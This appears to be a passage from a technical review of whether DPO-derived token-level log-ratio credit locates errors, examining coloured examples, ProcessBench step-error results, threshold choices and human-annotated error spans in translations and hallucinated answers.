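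Rescaling also hides the zero point. The ordinary tokens in the example have a credit of exactly zero, but rescaling makes them negative when the line break is included. It is unclear from the caption whether the researchers rescaled each solution separately. If they did, the same colour could stand for different credits in the chosen and rejected solutions. In the same paper, they also rescale rewards across a batch of answers before using them in reinforcement learning, where a few large line-break rewards would shrink the differences between all other tokens.

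Raw credits are also hard to compare between two models in a figure, because credit is proportional to beta and grows with the distance between the trained model and its reference. A token whose probability halves has a credit of −0.069 at a beta of 0.1 and −0.0069 at a beta of 0.01, so on a shared colour scale the second model would look almost blank. Jiang and colleagues used a beta of 0.01 for their own method on general instructions. For DPO, they selected beta from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 by performance but did not report which value they chose.

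The comparison by Lu and colleagues has a similar uncertainty. They trained one DPO model on the ordinary pairs alone and another on a larger set, to match the amount of data used for their own method. For the 7-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned themselves, the smaller set had about 12,000 pairs and the larger one about 30,000. They do not say which DPO model they used for the pictures. If it was the one trained on the smaller set, their own model had trained on more than twice as many pairs and had probably moved further from the reference model. Its colours would then be stronger on all kinds of tokens, including the wrong ones.

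Printing the credit for each token, or at least the rank of the wrong token within its answer, would remove most of these doubts. Rank does not change with beta, rescaling, or the size of a line break's reward.

Errors that span several tokens remain difficult even then. Jiang and colleagues grouped the differing tokens into spans and averaged the model's probabilities at each position within a span during DPO training on their edited pairs. The first token of a wrong span typically had a low probability, while the later tokens had notably higher ones because they fit what precedes them. This average over many spans is more informative than a single picture, but it measures the trained model's probability, not its ratio to the reference model. If credit follows the same pattern, "busted" would stand out and "knee" would not, so whether the score found the error would depend on whether one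 counts the span or its tokens.

### Correct totals

Jiang and colleagues support their picture with two measurements on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher total credit, was 73.60 per cent for their method and 72.19 per cent for DPO. The average margin between the two answers' totals was 0.74 for their method and 0.54 for DPO.

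Reward accuracy measures whether a model predicts which answer people preferred, and uses no information about where the errors are. The difference of 1.41 points is also small, about 14 pairs in every thousand. Still, in nearly 28 per cent of the held-out pairs, DPO's credits favoured the answer that people rejected. If the human preference was sound, at least some of the token credits in those pairs must be misleading.

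The margin is harder to interpret. Multiplying all credits by 1.37 would raise an average margin of 0.54 to 0.74 without changing the order of any two tokens or answers. A larger margin can therefore come from a larger beta or longer training as easily as from better judgement.

Q-RM produced more convincing token colours than the DPO-trained model but was worse at ranking whole answers. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, the DPO-trained model chose correctly 84.67 per cent of the time and Q-RM 82.21 per cent. DPO was also ahead in the other three categories. Alongside their coloured summaries, Rafailov and colleagues had cited the strong performance of DPO models on RewardBench's reasoning tasks as a further encouraging result. RewardBench compares total rewards for whole answers, so that result lends little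 support to the claim about tokens.

### From possible to frequent

A coloured example can prove that something is possible. If the reports about the salary summary are accurate, a model trained only on preferences between whole summaries can react to two separate errors in one text and not to most of the other words, which theory alone did not guarantee. A single failure, such as the missed "$135", shows that the score does not always work.

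Whether these examples show how often the score works depends on how they were chosen. Rafailov and colleagues describe their posts as a generic set from the test data and the salary post as representative, but they don't say how they drew them or how many others they looked at. Lu and colleagues do not explain their selection, and neither does the Q-RM paper. Jiang and colleagues say they sampled their pair from held-out data, but it is a single pair. None of this implies bad faith, since people naturally choose examples that illustrate their point. But if a score finds one error in ten, someone who inspects thirty answers should expect three good examples.

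Random selection would not have helped much with so few examples. If a score found the error 40 per cent of the time, it would have a 6 per cent chance of succeeding three times in a row and an 8 per cent chance of failing five times in a row, and neither outcome is rare enough to rule out that rate. The three successes reported by Rafailov and colleagues and the five failures reported by Lu and colleagues would therefore be compatible with the same success rate even if the examples had been chosen at random, and with selection they are compatible with almost any rate.

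## Tests against step-correctness labels in mathematics

Unlike the coloured examples, the mathematics benchmark ProcessBench contains thousands of solutions in which independent experts have marked the first wrong step. With a base model of 8 billion parameters, log-ratio credit clearly carries information about where the errors are, but with much smaller models it does about as well as a score computed without any preference training.

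### How ProcessBench labels and scores

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes its problems from the test sets of four public datasets: GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which contain problems of competition or olympiad difficulty. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, so every error is one that a model made unprompted. Because the models divided their solutions into paragraphs in very different ways, the researchers removed the line breaks and had another model insert new ones, so that each paragraph holds one complete step of reasoning.

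Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training looked for the earliest wrong step, using a reference solution. They counted miscalculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing conditions as errors. Three people judged each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. The researchers dropped solutions on which no three people agreed, which contributed to an overall discard rate of about 30 per cent. The first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8 per cent of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained. The hard subsets were labelled carefully, but some labels are probably wrong, and the errors that are hardest to locate are likely to be missing.

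| Subset | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions | Average steps in flawed solutions | Solutions with a right final answer that contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 5.3 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 6.8 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 8.9 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | 8.6 | 51.8% |

The last column shows that more than half of the Omni-MATH solutions that reached the right answer contain a wrong step. Any method that learns from final answers would train a model to approve these solutions, including their mistakes.

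The F1 score, as mentioned earlier, is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracies on flawed and on sound solutions:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{flawed}}\,a_{\text{sound}}}{a_{\text{flawed}} + a_{\text{sound}}}$$

A model that finds the first error in 20 per cent of flawed solutions and passes 80 per cent of sound ones gets an F1 of $2 \cdot 20 \cdot 80 / 100 = 32$, below the ordinary average of 50. A model that passes every solution gets zero. Most papers report the F1 on each subset and the unweighted average of the four, so the 400 GSM8K solutions count as much as the 1,000 in each other subset.

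A detector can score above zero on this scale without reading the text. If a quarter of all first errors fell on step 2, a detector could mark a random third of all solutions as correct and name step 2 in the rest. It would be right on 16.7 per cent of flawed solutions and 33.3 per cent of sound ones, for an F1 of 22. If only a fifth of the errors fell on that step, the best such detector would reach 19. The true share is probably close to these values or somewhat lower, since Zheng and colleagues found many of the first errors in the early steps. Scores in the low twenties are therefore weak evidence that a method can locate errors.

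### From token credits to a verdict

Log-ratio credit is assigned to individual tokens, but ProcessBench labels whole steps, so a test has to convert one into the other. The usual procedure adds up the credits of all tokens in a step and applies the sigmoid function to the sum, which gives a score between 0 and 1. It reports the first step whose score falls below a threshold as the error. If no step does, it judges the solution correct.

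The sigmoid preserves order, so a threshold of 0.5 on the sigmoid is the same as a threshold of 0 on the sum, and 0.45 is the same as −0.20. The sigmoid also makes the score look like a probability, which is misleading for a DPO-RM because DPO training applies the sigmoid to the gap between two answers, never to a single answer's total. Reading the score as a probability is more justified for an implicit PRM, whose training applies the sigmoid to the total of one complete solution, but neither kind of training applies it to a single step.

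Small values of beta also push the scores close together. If training made each token in a 50-token step 5 per cent less probable, then at a beta of 0.05 the token rewards sum to −0.13 and the step scores 0.47. This step would be flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.45, so a modest change in the threshold can change the classification of many steps.

Adding up the credits in a step can also hide an error that the individual token credits show. In the earlier example with ten tokens, the wrong number had a credit of −0.05, the lowest in the solution, and a line break had +0.30. If both belong to the same step, the sum is +0.25 and the score is 0.56, so the step passes. A miss on ProcessBench can therefore occur even when the wrong token had the lowest credit, and a hit can come from low credits on other words in the step.

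### Scoring the whole prefix or the step alone

Testers must also decide whether the sum covers only the current step or everything written so far. If the credits in a solution's three steps add up to +3.0, −1.0 and −1.5, the second and third steps have negative scores when summed separately, but the running totals are all positive, at +3.0, +2.0 and +0.5.

| Step | Sum for the step | Sum for the prefix | Prefix score | Step score |
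|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.0 | +3.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | −1.0 | +2.0 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 3 | −1.5 | +0.5 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

With a threshold of 0.5, prefix scoring finds no error, while step scoring flags step 2. The two methods always agree on the first step but can differ on later steps.

The theory of an ideal DPO-trained model explains the prefix result. In such a model, the credits up to any point add up to the change in prefix value since the prompt, plus the rewards and penalties so far. A prefix sum below zero means that the current prefix value plus those rewards and penalties is lower than the value at the prompt. In the example, the strong opening raised this total so much that it stays above its starting level after two bad steps. Prefix scoring will therefore tend to report errors late, or miss them, in solutions that begin well.

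Step scoring has no such cushion, but it flags every step whose credits sum to less than zero, even slightly. Many correct steps will be flagged, because once training has changed the model, tokens drawn from the reference model have negative credit on average.

Gao and colleagues measured both versions. They attribute prefix scoring to the public evaluation code of Yuan and colleagues, and they used step scoring for their own main results because it gave higher averages for every log-ratio model. These are the average F1 scores on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters:

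| Model | Prefix scoring | Step scoring |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-RM | 23.2 | 27.8 |
| Implicit PRM | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| Prefix-value model | 32.1 | 39.1 |

The choice between prefix and step scoring changes the implicit PRM's score by 1.6 points, the DPO-RM's by 4.6, and that of the prefix-value model, which Gao and colleagues designed, by 7.0. The implicit PRM scores slightly higher than the DPO-RM under prefix scoring but lower under step scoring.

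Gao and colleagues designed the prefix-value model so that training directly constrains the prefix score that users later read off. Surprisingly, the model locates errors better when the score covers only the current step, which training constrains less directly. One likely reason is that a doubtful opening lowers the score of every later prefix and a strong one raises it, whereas the change within a step shows where the outlook moved.

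In the December 2024 version of the paper that introduced implicit PRMs, Yuan and colleagues tested the models on the task described earlier, choosing among complete solutions, and scored each solution by its lowest step score. They did not test whether the models locate errors. A model can do well at this task without giving the wrong step its lowest score, as long as the lowest score in the incorrect solution is below the lowest score in a correct one. Their claim that outcome training also produces a step-level reward model therefore rested on a proof and on answer selection.

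### Five methods on four base models

The most direct evidence about DPO comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained and compared several reward models on each of four base models. They first fine-tuned each base model on about 230,000 worked solutions, then had it write five solutions to each training problem. An automatic checker compared the final answers with the known ones, and each problem with both right and wrong solutions supplied one pair. The DPO-RM therefore learned from verified answers, without human preferences.

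The DPO-RM and the implicit PRM both used a beta of 0.05. The researchers also trained Q-RM, the separate scoring network from *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, and included a method called EndoRM. They took EndoRM's token rewards from the fine-tuned model alone, so its results show how well that model performs before any training on pairs.

Their own prefix-value model is trained so that the average log-ratio credit of every prefix clears a margin, above zero for right solutions and below zero for wrong ones. Averaging prevents long prefixes from having large scores just because they are long. They use a beta of 10 and a margin of 5, so reaching the margin means making the tokens of a right solution about 1.65 times as probable as under the reference model, on geometric average, and those of a wrong solution about 0.61 times as probable. The margin applies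 from the first token on, so the model cannot meet it by changing only the probabilities of the final tokens.

| Base model | DPO-RM | Implicit PRM | Q-RM | Prefix-value model | EndoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 38.2 | 39.1 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 34.0 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 37.7 | 38.3 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.3 | 45.6 | 30.8 |

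The prefix-value model has the highest average in every row. Q-RM clearly beats the DPO-RM on two base models, including by 2.9 points on Qwen3-8B, and ties with it on Llama-3.2-1B. Gao and colleagues write that the sequence-level methods underperform both alternatives, but those methods underperform Q-RM on only three of the four base models.

The comparison with EndoRM, which uses only the fine-tuned model, is a better test of whether DPO's credit finds errors. DPO was worse than EndoRM at finding errors on the two smallest base models, but beat it by 3.1 points on Llama-3.2-3B and by 11.6 on Qwen3-8B. EndoRM itself may not be finding many errors. Its average stays between 28.8 and 30.8 although the base models differ more than tenfold in size. This would be expected if its score mostly flags certain positions in a solution, since a score that reflected mathematical understanding should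 improve with a better model.

The same division appears in the subsets. On OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the DPO-RM scored 23.5 and 22.9 with Qwen3-0.6B, and 21.2 and 22.0 with Llama-3.2-1B, about what a detector that ignores the text could reach under the assumptions above. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 36.0 and 33.3 on the same subsets, 48.2 on MATH and 52.2 on GSM8K, scores that no fixed guess about position would achieve.

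Two variants of the prefix-value model suggest that finding errors depends partly on which tokens the loss emphasizes. When Gao and colleagues gave more weight to early tokens, the average F1 on Qwen3-0.6B rose from 39.1 to 40.1, and when they emphasized late tokens, it fell to 37.2. On Llama-3.2-1B, emphasizing early tokens raised F1 from 34.0 to 35.3, and emphasizing late tokens lowered it to 32.4. Whether the final answer is right is easiest to predict from late tokens, so emphasizing them rewards the model for predicting the outcome. The gain from emphasizing early tokens could also arise because many of the benchmark's first errors occur early. Removing the margin lowered F1 by about 2 points.

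### The narrow gap at 8 billion parameters

The prefix-value model's lead over the DPO-RM shrinks from 11.3 points on Qwen3-0.6B to 3.2 on Qwen3-8B, because the DPO-RM gains 14.6 points from the larger base model and the prefix-value model gains only 6.5.

A plausible explanation is that a larger model already has most of what it needs to recognize a false step. A single adjustment, learning to avoid such steps, would then help it with many problems, while a model that cannot check the arithmetic would have to use something else, such as length or phrasing. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B solved 60.8 per cent of 500 MATH problems, and the other three base models solved between 10.7 and 33.2 per cent. But solving more problems did not always go with locating errors better, since the fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B solved more of them than Llama-3.2-3B and its DPO-RM located errors less well.

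The prefix-value model learns to estimate the chance of success rather than correctness, so it may also be approaching a limit that a larger base model does not remove. The experimental setup could also explain the result. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but fine-tuned the other three models in full. Qwen3-8B is also their only model of that size, and they report one score per method.

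A second group's results make it more likely that the gap between the DPO-trained model and methods designed to improve on it really is narrow. These results come from a different model family, different data and a different competing method. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using training data that Yuan and colleagues had assembled. Its own model, TCRM, is an ordinary reward model with two extra penalties, one on differences between its output at each token and its output at the end, and one on jumps between neighbouring tokens. Like the prefix-value model, it learns to predict the final outcome from every prefix. TCRM averaged 44.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 43.2 for a log-ratio model trained with the DPO loss and 42.8 for an implicit PRM.

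### Solutions in an unfamiliar format

Gao and colleagues partly blame DPO's poor result on a change of format between training and test. Their models were fine-tuned to divide reasoning into tagged actions such as ASSESS, ADVANCE and VERIFY, and the reward models learned from solutions those models wrote. ProcessBench solutions are plain paragraphs. The researchers note that the same DPO reward models were competitive at choosing among complete solutions in the tagged format.

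Log-ratio credit is vulnerable to such a shift because it depends on the probabilities of exact wording. At the start of an untagged paragraph, the trained model and the reference model may both put most of their probability on a tag, leaving very little for the actual first word. The ratio of two very small probabilities is erratic. If training happened to make that word ten times less probable, its credit at a beta of 0.05 would be −0.115, a larger penalty than the combined penalty for three tokens whose probabilities had each halved. A step could then be marked incorrect because of its first word.

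The experiment does not isolate this effect, because a model could be good at choosing among complete solutions but bad at finding the wrong step even if the format never changed. Isolating it would require error labels on solutions in the tagged style.

Nikulkov's result is some evidence against format being the main problem for larger models. His training solutions came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also wrote 526 of ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions. Apart from the new paragraph breaks, the benchmark's text was therefore much closer to his DPO-trained model's training data than to that of Gao and colleagues' model. Yet his model scored only slightly higher, 43.2 against 42.4. The base models, data and thresholds differ, so there could still be a format penalty of a few points, but a large one seems unlikely for models of this size.

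The subject of the training data appears to matter more. When Nikulkov trained TCRM on general preference data instead of mathematics, its average fell from 44.9 to 23.7. TCRM does not use a log ratio, so the drop may be different for DPO-RMs. But the ProcessBench scores for log-ratio credit come from models trained on mathematics with verified answers, so they may overstate how well log-ratio credit works in the many DPO-trained models that learned from preferences between chat answers.

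### Beside models that learned from step labels

Models trained on step labels do much better. The table sets the 8-billion-parameter results beside others on the same benchmark.

| Model | Parameters | Training signal | Average F1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 7 billion | Success of continuations sampled from each step | 31.5 | Zheng and colleagues |
| DPO-RM on Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | Pairs of right and wrong solutions | 42.4 | Gao and colleagues |
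| DPO-RM on Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | Pairs of right and wrong solutions | 43.2 | Nikulkov |
| TCRM | 8 billion | Final answers | 44.9 | Nikulkov |
| Prefix-value model on Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | Final answers | 45.6 | Gao and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 7 billion | Step labels by people | 56.5 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 72 billion | Step labels | 78.3 | Nikulkov |

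The model that scores 78.3 is nine times the size of the DPO-RMs, so its score overstates what the labels alone contribute. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K is a fairer comparison because it is about as large as the DPO-RMs, and it scores 13 to 14 points higher than they do. However, it starts from a model specialized in mathematics, and neither DPO-RM does. No published comparison changes only the kind of supervision.

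Log-ratio credit compares better with other methods trained without human step labels. Both 8-billion-parameter DPO-RMs score well above Math-Shepherd, even though Math-Shepherd's training data include an estimate of each step's quality.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a similar order among newer models. Its method beat a model trained on step labels in the same set-up by 9.2 per cent, but a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM model with much more step supervision scored highest overall. A model trained on automatically guessed step labels did very badly.

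Models trained on whole-solution labels can apparently score above the forties. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, trained a process reward model on the principle that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one step is wrong. Their model estimates, for each prefix, the probability that it already contains an error. It then averages these estimates, giving more weight to the higher ones, and training compares only this average with the label of the whole solution. With whole-solution labels from PRM800K, a dataset in which people had judged the steps, the model averaged 64.3, and 62.0 when 20 per cent of the labels were noise. Both scores are higher than the 56.5 of the model that Zheng and colleagues trained on the step labels of PRM800K, though the two training set-ups may differ in other ways.

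Jia and colleagues attribute the weakness of log-ratio models to summing step scores because, they write, this gives every step equal credit. Like a similar objection from Jiang and colleagues, this is wrong if taken literally, but it is true of the training signal because the loss itself does not single out the wrong step.

Their first attempt shows how easily a model can fit whole-solution labels without locating errors. They trained on only the single most suspicious prefix, the most literal version of their principle. The model soon gave informative estimates only for the complete solution and a trivial value for every earlier prefix. This still predicted the label well, because the complete solution contains all the evidence. The two-token example showed the same problem with invented numbers.

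The remaining alternative, prompting, needs no reward training. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues asked general models to name the first wrong paragraph. o1-mini had an average F1 of 87.9 and the open model QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5, both far above any 8-billion-parameter DPO-RM. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model from which Yuan and colleagues trained their implicit PRMs, averaged only 5.1 when prompted, compared with 43.2 after DPO training. The prompted model named the right step in 32 to 44 per cent of flawed solutions, depending on the subset, but its F1 was low because it also flagged errors in more than 90 per cent of the sound ones. Part of the apparent gain from DPO training may arise because a log-ratio score has a threshold that can be adjusted, whereas a prompted answer does not.

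### Thresholds chosen on one subset

For two models that give each step a numerical score and so need a threshold, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 on GSM8K and applied it to all four subsets. They then repeated the evaluation with the best threshold for each subset. For the larger model, Skywork-PRM-7B, this raised F1 from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench, 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH and 53.6 to 54.4 on MATH. The average over all four subsets rose from 42.1 to 43.9.

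These gains are as large as some reported improvements, such as TCRM's 1.7-point lead over the DPO-trained model. Nikulkov used GSM8K to choose both the threshold and the scoring method, so his GSM8K figures come from data he had already used to set up the test.

A threshold that suits GSM8K can be too strict elsewhere. At the GSM8K threshold, Skywork-PRM-7B passed only 31.9 per cent of the sound OlympiadBench solutions. At OlympiadBench's own threshold, it passed 48.1 per cent and found slightly more of the errors, 18.9 per cent compared with 17.9. The GSM8K threshold is too strict partly because sound solutions are longer in OlympiadBench, averaging 8.7 steps compared with 5.1. If each sound step passes 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a sound five-step solution passes 77 per cent of the time and a nine-step one 63 per cent.

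Of the two DPO-RMs with 8 billion parameters, Nikulkov's scored 72.1 on GSM8K, 46.0 on MATH, 28.0 on OlympiadBench and 26.7 on Omni-MATH, while Gao and colleagues' scored 52.2, 48.2, 36.0 and 33.3. Their averages across the four benchmarks are within a point of each other, but without GSM8K they are 33.6 and 39.2. Tuning on GSM8K would produce this pattern, but different base models and training data could also explain it.

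Gao and colleagues do not state the threshold behind their ProcessBench scores. If it was 0.5 for every model, the DPO-RM was at a disadvantage, because its loss constrains only the difference between two answers' scores, not the level of a single step's score. Some of its deficit would then reflect a badly placed threshold rather than a failure to rank the wrong step low. If they tuned a threshold for each model, this objection doesn't apply, but it matters which data they tuned it on. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* avoids the issue by fixing the threshold at 0.5 in advance, which is reasonable for a model that estimates the probability that a prefix is valid.

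The small number of test solutions also makes small differences unreliable. With 241 sound solutions in Omni-MATH, an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points. On Qwen3-8B, the prefix-value model's 0.3-point lead over Q-RM is too small to be meaningful, and the 3.2-point gap between it and the DPO-RM is weak evidence at best, since each model was trained only once.

### Labels that stop at the first error

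ProcessBench has no labels after the first wrong step. If a solution wrongly finds that $x = 2$ and then correctly doubles it to 4, people can reasonably disagree about whether the doubling is an error. Zheng and colleagues avoid this dispute by asking only for the earliest error. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) adopts the convention that every step after the first error is wrong. Jia and colleagues label prefixes, which has a similar effect because once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too.

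The convention matters for a score like log-ratio credit, which need not stay low after an error. Suppose a solution has a false second step followed by three steps of valid algebra, and its steps score 0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. Under the F1, this is a complete success. If all later steps count as wrong, the same scores contain one hit and three misses. The first judgement makes sense for a reader who wants to find the error, but if the scores are used for training, the last three reward the model for continuing a solution that has already gone wrong.

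On flawed solutions, the benchmark gives a zero to a method that flags step 3 when the error is in step 4, the same score as a method that reports no error. This scoring particularly affects DPO-trained models if their low credit often falls a step or so before the first false statement, as the theory predicts. Nobody has reported how far the flagged steps were from the marked ones, so we can't tell from the published scores how often this happened.

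F1 also doesn't show which of the two accuracies is low. On OlympiadBench, Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, prompted to look for errors, located 19.5 per cent of them and passed 97.3 per cent of the error-free solutions, for an F1 of 32.5. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct located more errors, 26.5 per cent, but passed only 33.9 per cent of the error-free solutions, for an F1 of 29.7. Someone who wants to flag as many errors as possible for checking might prefer the 7B model despite its lower F1.

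*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports both accuracies and the F1, and compares its model with the same base model prompted as a judge. Gao and colleagues report only the F1 for their log-ratio models. Their DPO-RM on Qwen3-0.6B could have reached its F1 of 27.8 by missing most errors, by raising false alarms on most sound solutions, or by flagging flawed solutions at the wrong step. Only the last would show that the credit points to the wrong place. A better threshold might correct much of the other two problems.

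## Tests against error spans and hallucinated passages marked by people

ProcessBench tests whether a score finds the wrong step in a mathematical solution, but someone checking a summary or a translation needs to know which words are wrong. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether log-ratio credit finds those words. Six searches of the preprint server arXiv in October 2026 found no study that scored it against spans people had marked in summaries, dialogue, long answers or translations. Five searches were by method, including one that named the hallucination dataset RAGTruth and one that named the fine-grained human feedback data, and the sixth was for translation error spans. The searches did not cover dialogue datasets, FAVA (another collection of annotated hallucinations) or work published only outside arXiv, so a test may exist there.

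### The studies that come closest

In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a translation model of 602 million parameters. Their data was about 59,000 translations, from English into German and from Chinese into English, by top systems at a yearly workshop where translation systems compete. Professional translators had marked the errors, and the researchers paired all translations of the same text whose total error scores differed. They had a reference model, a DPO-trained model and thousands of texts with marked errors, which is all the material such a test needs, but they did not report the token rewards of the marked words.

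They did plot something similar for a model trained with their own method, which learns directly from the marked spans. For four translations, they showed how far each token rose or fell in the model's ranking of its whole vocabulary during training. Like log-ratio credit, this compares a model before and after training. The tokens that lost rank within a marked error varied from one translation to the next. The plot is no evidence that DPO can find errors from preferences alone, because this model had learned from the spans and the four translations came from its training data.

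The DPO-trained model translated better than the reference model in both language pairs, but not consistently better than a model fine-tuned on all the same translations, errors included. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of tracing a judgement about a whole text back to particular words. That is plausible, but testing the credit assigned to each token would have been more direct.

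*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tests whether a log ratio of the same form is localized, but it compares two prompts instead of two models. Llama 3.1 8B scored each text once with a prompt that described a user's preference, such as a preference for mornings, and once with that detail left empty. The paper concludes that the difference in log probability was concentrated on the words related to the preference. As with the hand-edited summaries, the researchers chose those words themselves, and the words were not errors marked by an independent annotator. The paper also cites Rafailov and colleagues for the same behaviour in DPO-trained models, and so treats the coloured examples as an established result.

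*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, combines log ratios with human feedback on parts of a text. It sums the log ratios of the tokens in each span and trains the model to raise the sum where the feedback was positive and lower it where the feedback was negative. But each span is an agent's complete response to one request, which is much longer than a typical error span. Training also fits the sum to the feedback, so the sum is not an independent prediction of the feedback.

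### Comparing two models' surprise

The nearest published measurement is in *Ask a Local* (Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues, 2025), which looks for words that one language model gives a lower probability than other models do. In one example, an answer wrongly names Philip II, instead of Charles II, as the last Habsburg king of Spain. A model trained on Spanish text gave "Philip" a much lower probability than models trained on other languages did. When the answer had the correct name, "Charles" also got a fairly low probability, but the Spanish model's was not notably lower than the others'. Comparing models can therefore distinguish a wrong word from one that is unusual but correct.

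Log-ratio credit relies on a similar comparison. A token has negative credit when the DPO-trained model gives it a lower probability than the reference model does. If DPO has taught the model to recognize a kind of mistake, the trained model should play the same role as the Spanish model.

Creo and colleagues tested their method on answers in 14 languages in which people had marked the hallucinations, but it did poorly. Its intersection over union (the amount of text that both the method and the annotators marked, divided by the amount that either marked) averages 0.31 across the languages, while marking every word as hallucinated gives 0.3. Its rank correlation with the human marks averages 0.26, compared with zero for marking every word, so the method gives some information about where the errors are. Other methods reach about 0.6 on similar measures.

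These figures do not show how well a two-model comparison works by itself. About half of the score was the average surprise of all the models, and another language model set the boundaries of each marked span. The researchers tuned the threshold on English alone, and the best value flagged nearly every word that scored above its answer's average. None of the models was a before-and-after pair from DPO training. The experiment shows that the idea can look convincing in one example but perform weakly on hundreds, and the same may be true of the coloured summaries.

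### What annotators marked

Zhang and colleagues used translations labeled under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which translators mark each error span and give it a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. A major error counts for 5 points, a minor one for 1, a minor punctuation error for 0.1, and a passage that is not a translation for 25. Because the researchers paired any two translations with different totals, a single comma error could decide which one was preferred. Low credit for some punctuation might therefore be justified in a model trained on these pairs, but not in one whose training data did not penalize it.

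RAGTruth contains responses that language models were supposed to base on a supplied text when answering questions, summarizing, or turning structured data into prose. People marked the hallucinated spans as evident or subtle conflicts with the source, or as evident or subtle introductions of baseless information. These four categories would be useful in a test of log-ratio credit, because preference training can only teach a model about errors that influenced the judges. If the credit found evident conflicts but missed subtle ones, that might be because the people who compared the summaries had missed the subtle ones too.

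How much text annotators mark depends partly on their instructions. For *DEEPO* (2026), two trained annotators marked unsupported objects, attributes, counts, and relations in space or time in answers about images and videos. They had to label articles, connectives and other function words as sound. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) isolated only the smallest wrong part of each false claim. In the claim that total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024, they would mark only "11.4%". An annotator who marks the whole claim labels several times as many tokens as wrong for the same mistake.

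Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, used a dataset in which professional editors corrected translations instead of marking the errors, and counted the edited words as errors. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, used part of RAGTruth. The share of marked tokens differs widely between these datasets.

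| Texts | Source of the marks | Share of tokens marked | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-to-English translations | Professional translators | 13.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| English-to-German translations | Professional translators | 11.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Translations of social posts and biomedical abstracts | Corrections by professional editors | 17% | Sarti and colleagues |
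| Failed answers about images | Two trained annotators | 6.4% | *DEEPO* |
| Failed answers about videos | Two trained annotators | 7.1% | *DEEPO* |
| RAGTruth answers by Mistral 7B | Human annotators | 5.6% | Computed from the counts of Gupta and Buscaldi |
| Answers to financial questions | A language model | 2.8% | Li and colleagues |

The share of marked tokens also varied widely between texts. In the English-to-German translations, its standard deviation was 19.6 points and its mean was 11.0, so many translations must have had few or no marked tokens while some had a large share. A pooled result would therefore depend heavily on the worst translations.

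### How far annotators agree

Two people who mark errors in the same text often disagree, which limits how well any score can match their marks. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured this on translations that had gone through three independent rounds of MQM annotation. They compared sets of marks using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of one set's spans that match the other's) and recall (the share of the other set's spans that the first set covers). The F1 between human rounds was 0.51 when spans counted as a match if they shared at least one character, and 0.43 when the researchers counted overlapping characters instead.

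Agreement was better on major errors (0.45) than on minor ones (0.33), although these figures count a match only when the annotators also chose the same severity. Agreement on which texts contained no errors was only 0.10. The texts were mostly long, and Almaghout and colleagues suggest that annotators who found a translation nearly perfect still disagreed about whether some small flaw counted as an error. In a test of log-ratio credit, even the texts marked error-free are therefore uncertain, and some apparent false alarms might be errors to a different translator.

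The best of four language models given only the annotation guidelines reached an F1 of 0.44 on whether spans overlapped at all, fairly close to human agreement. The models' agreement on minor errors was much lower, between 0.12 and 0.17. An F1 of 0.5 would therefore be an excellent result for log-ratio credit on these translations, and any method would fail a test that required values near 1.

Annotators can agree much more closely when the errors are more concrete. The two annotators in *DEEPO* reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 on image answers and 0.81 on video answers. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The paper also checked half of the answers with the model GPT-4V, which agreed with the human marks on 92 per cent of tokens. If that figure counts all tokens, it is weaker evidence than it seems, because an annotator who marked nothing would agree on about 93 per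 cent.

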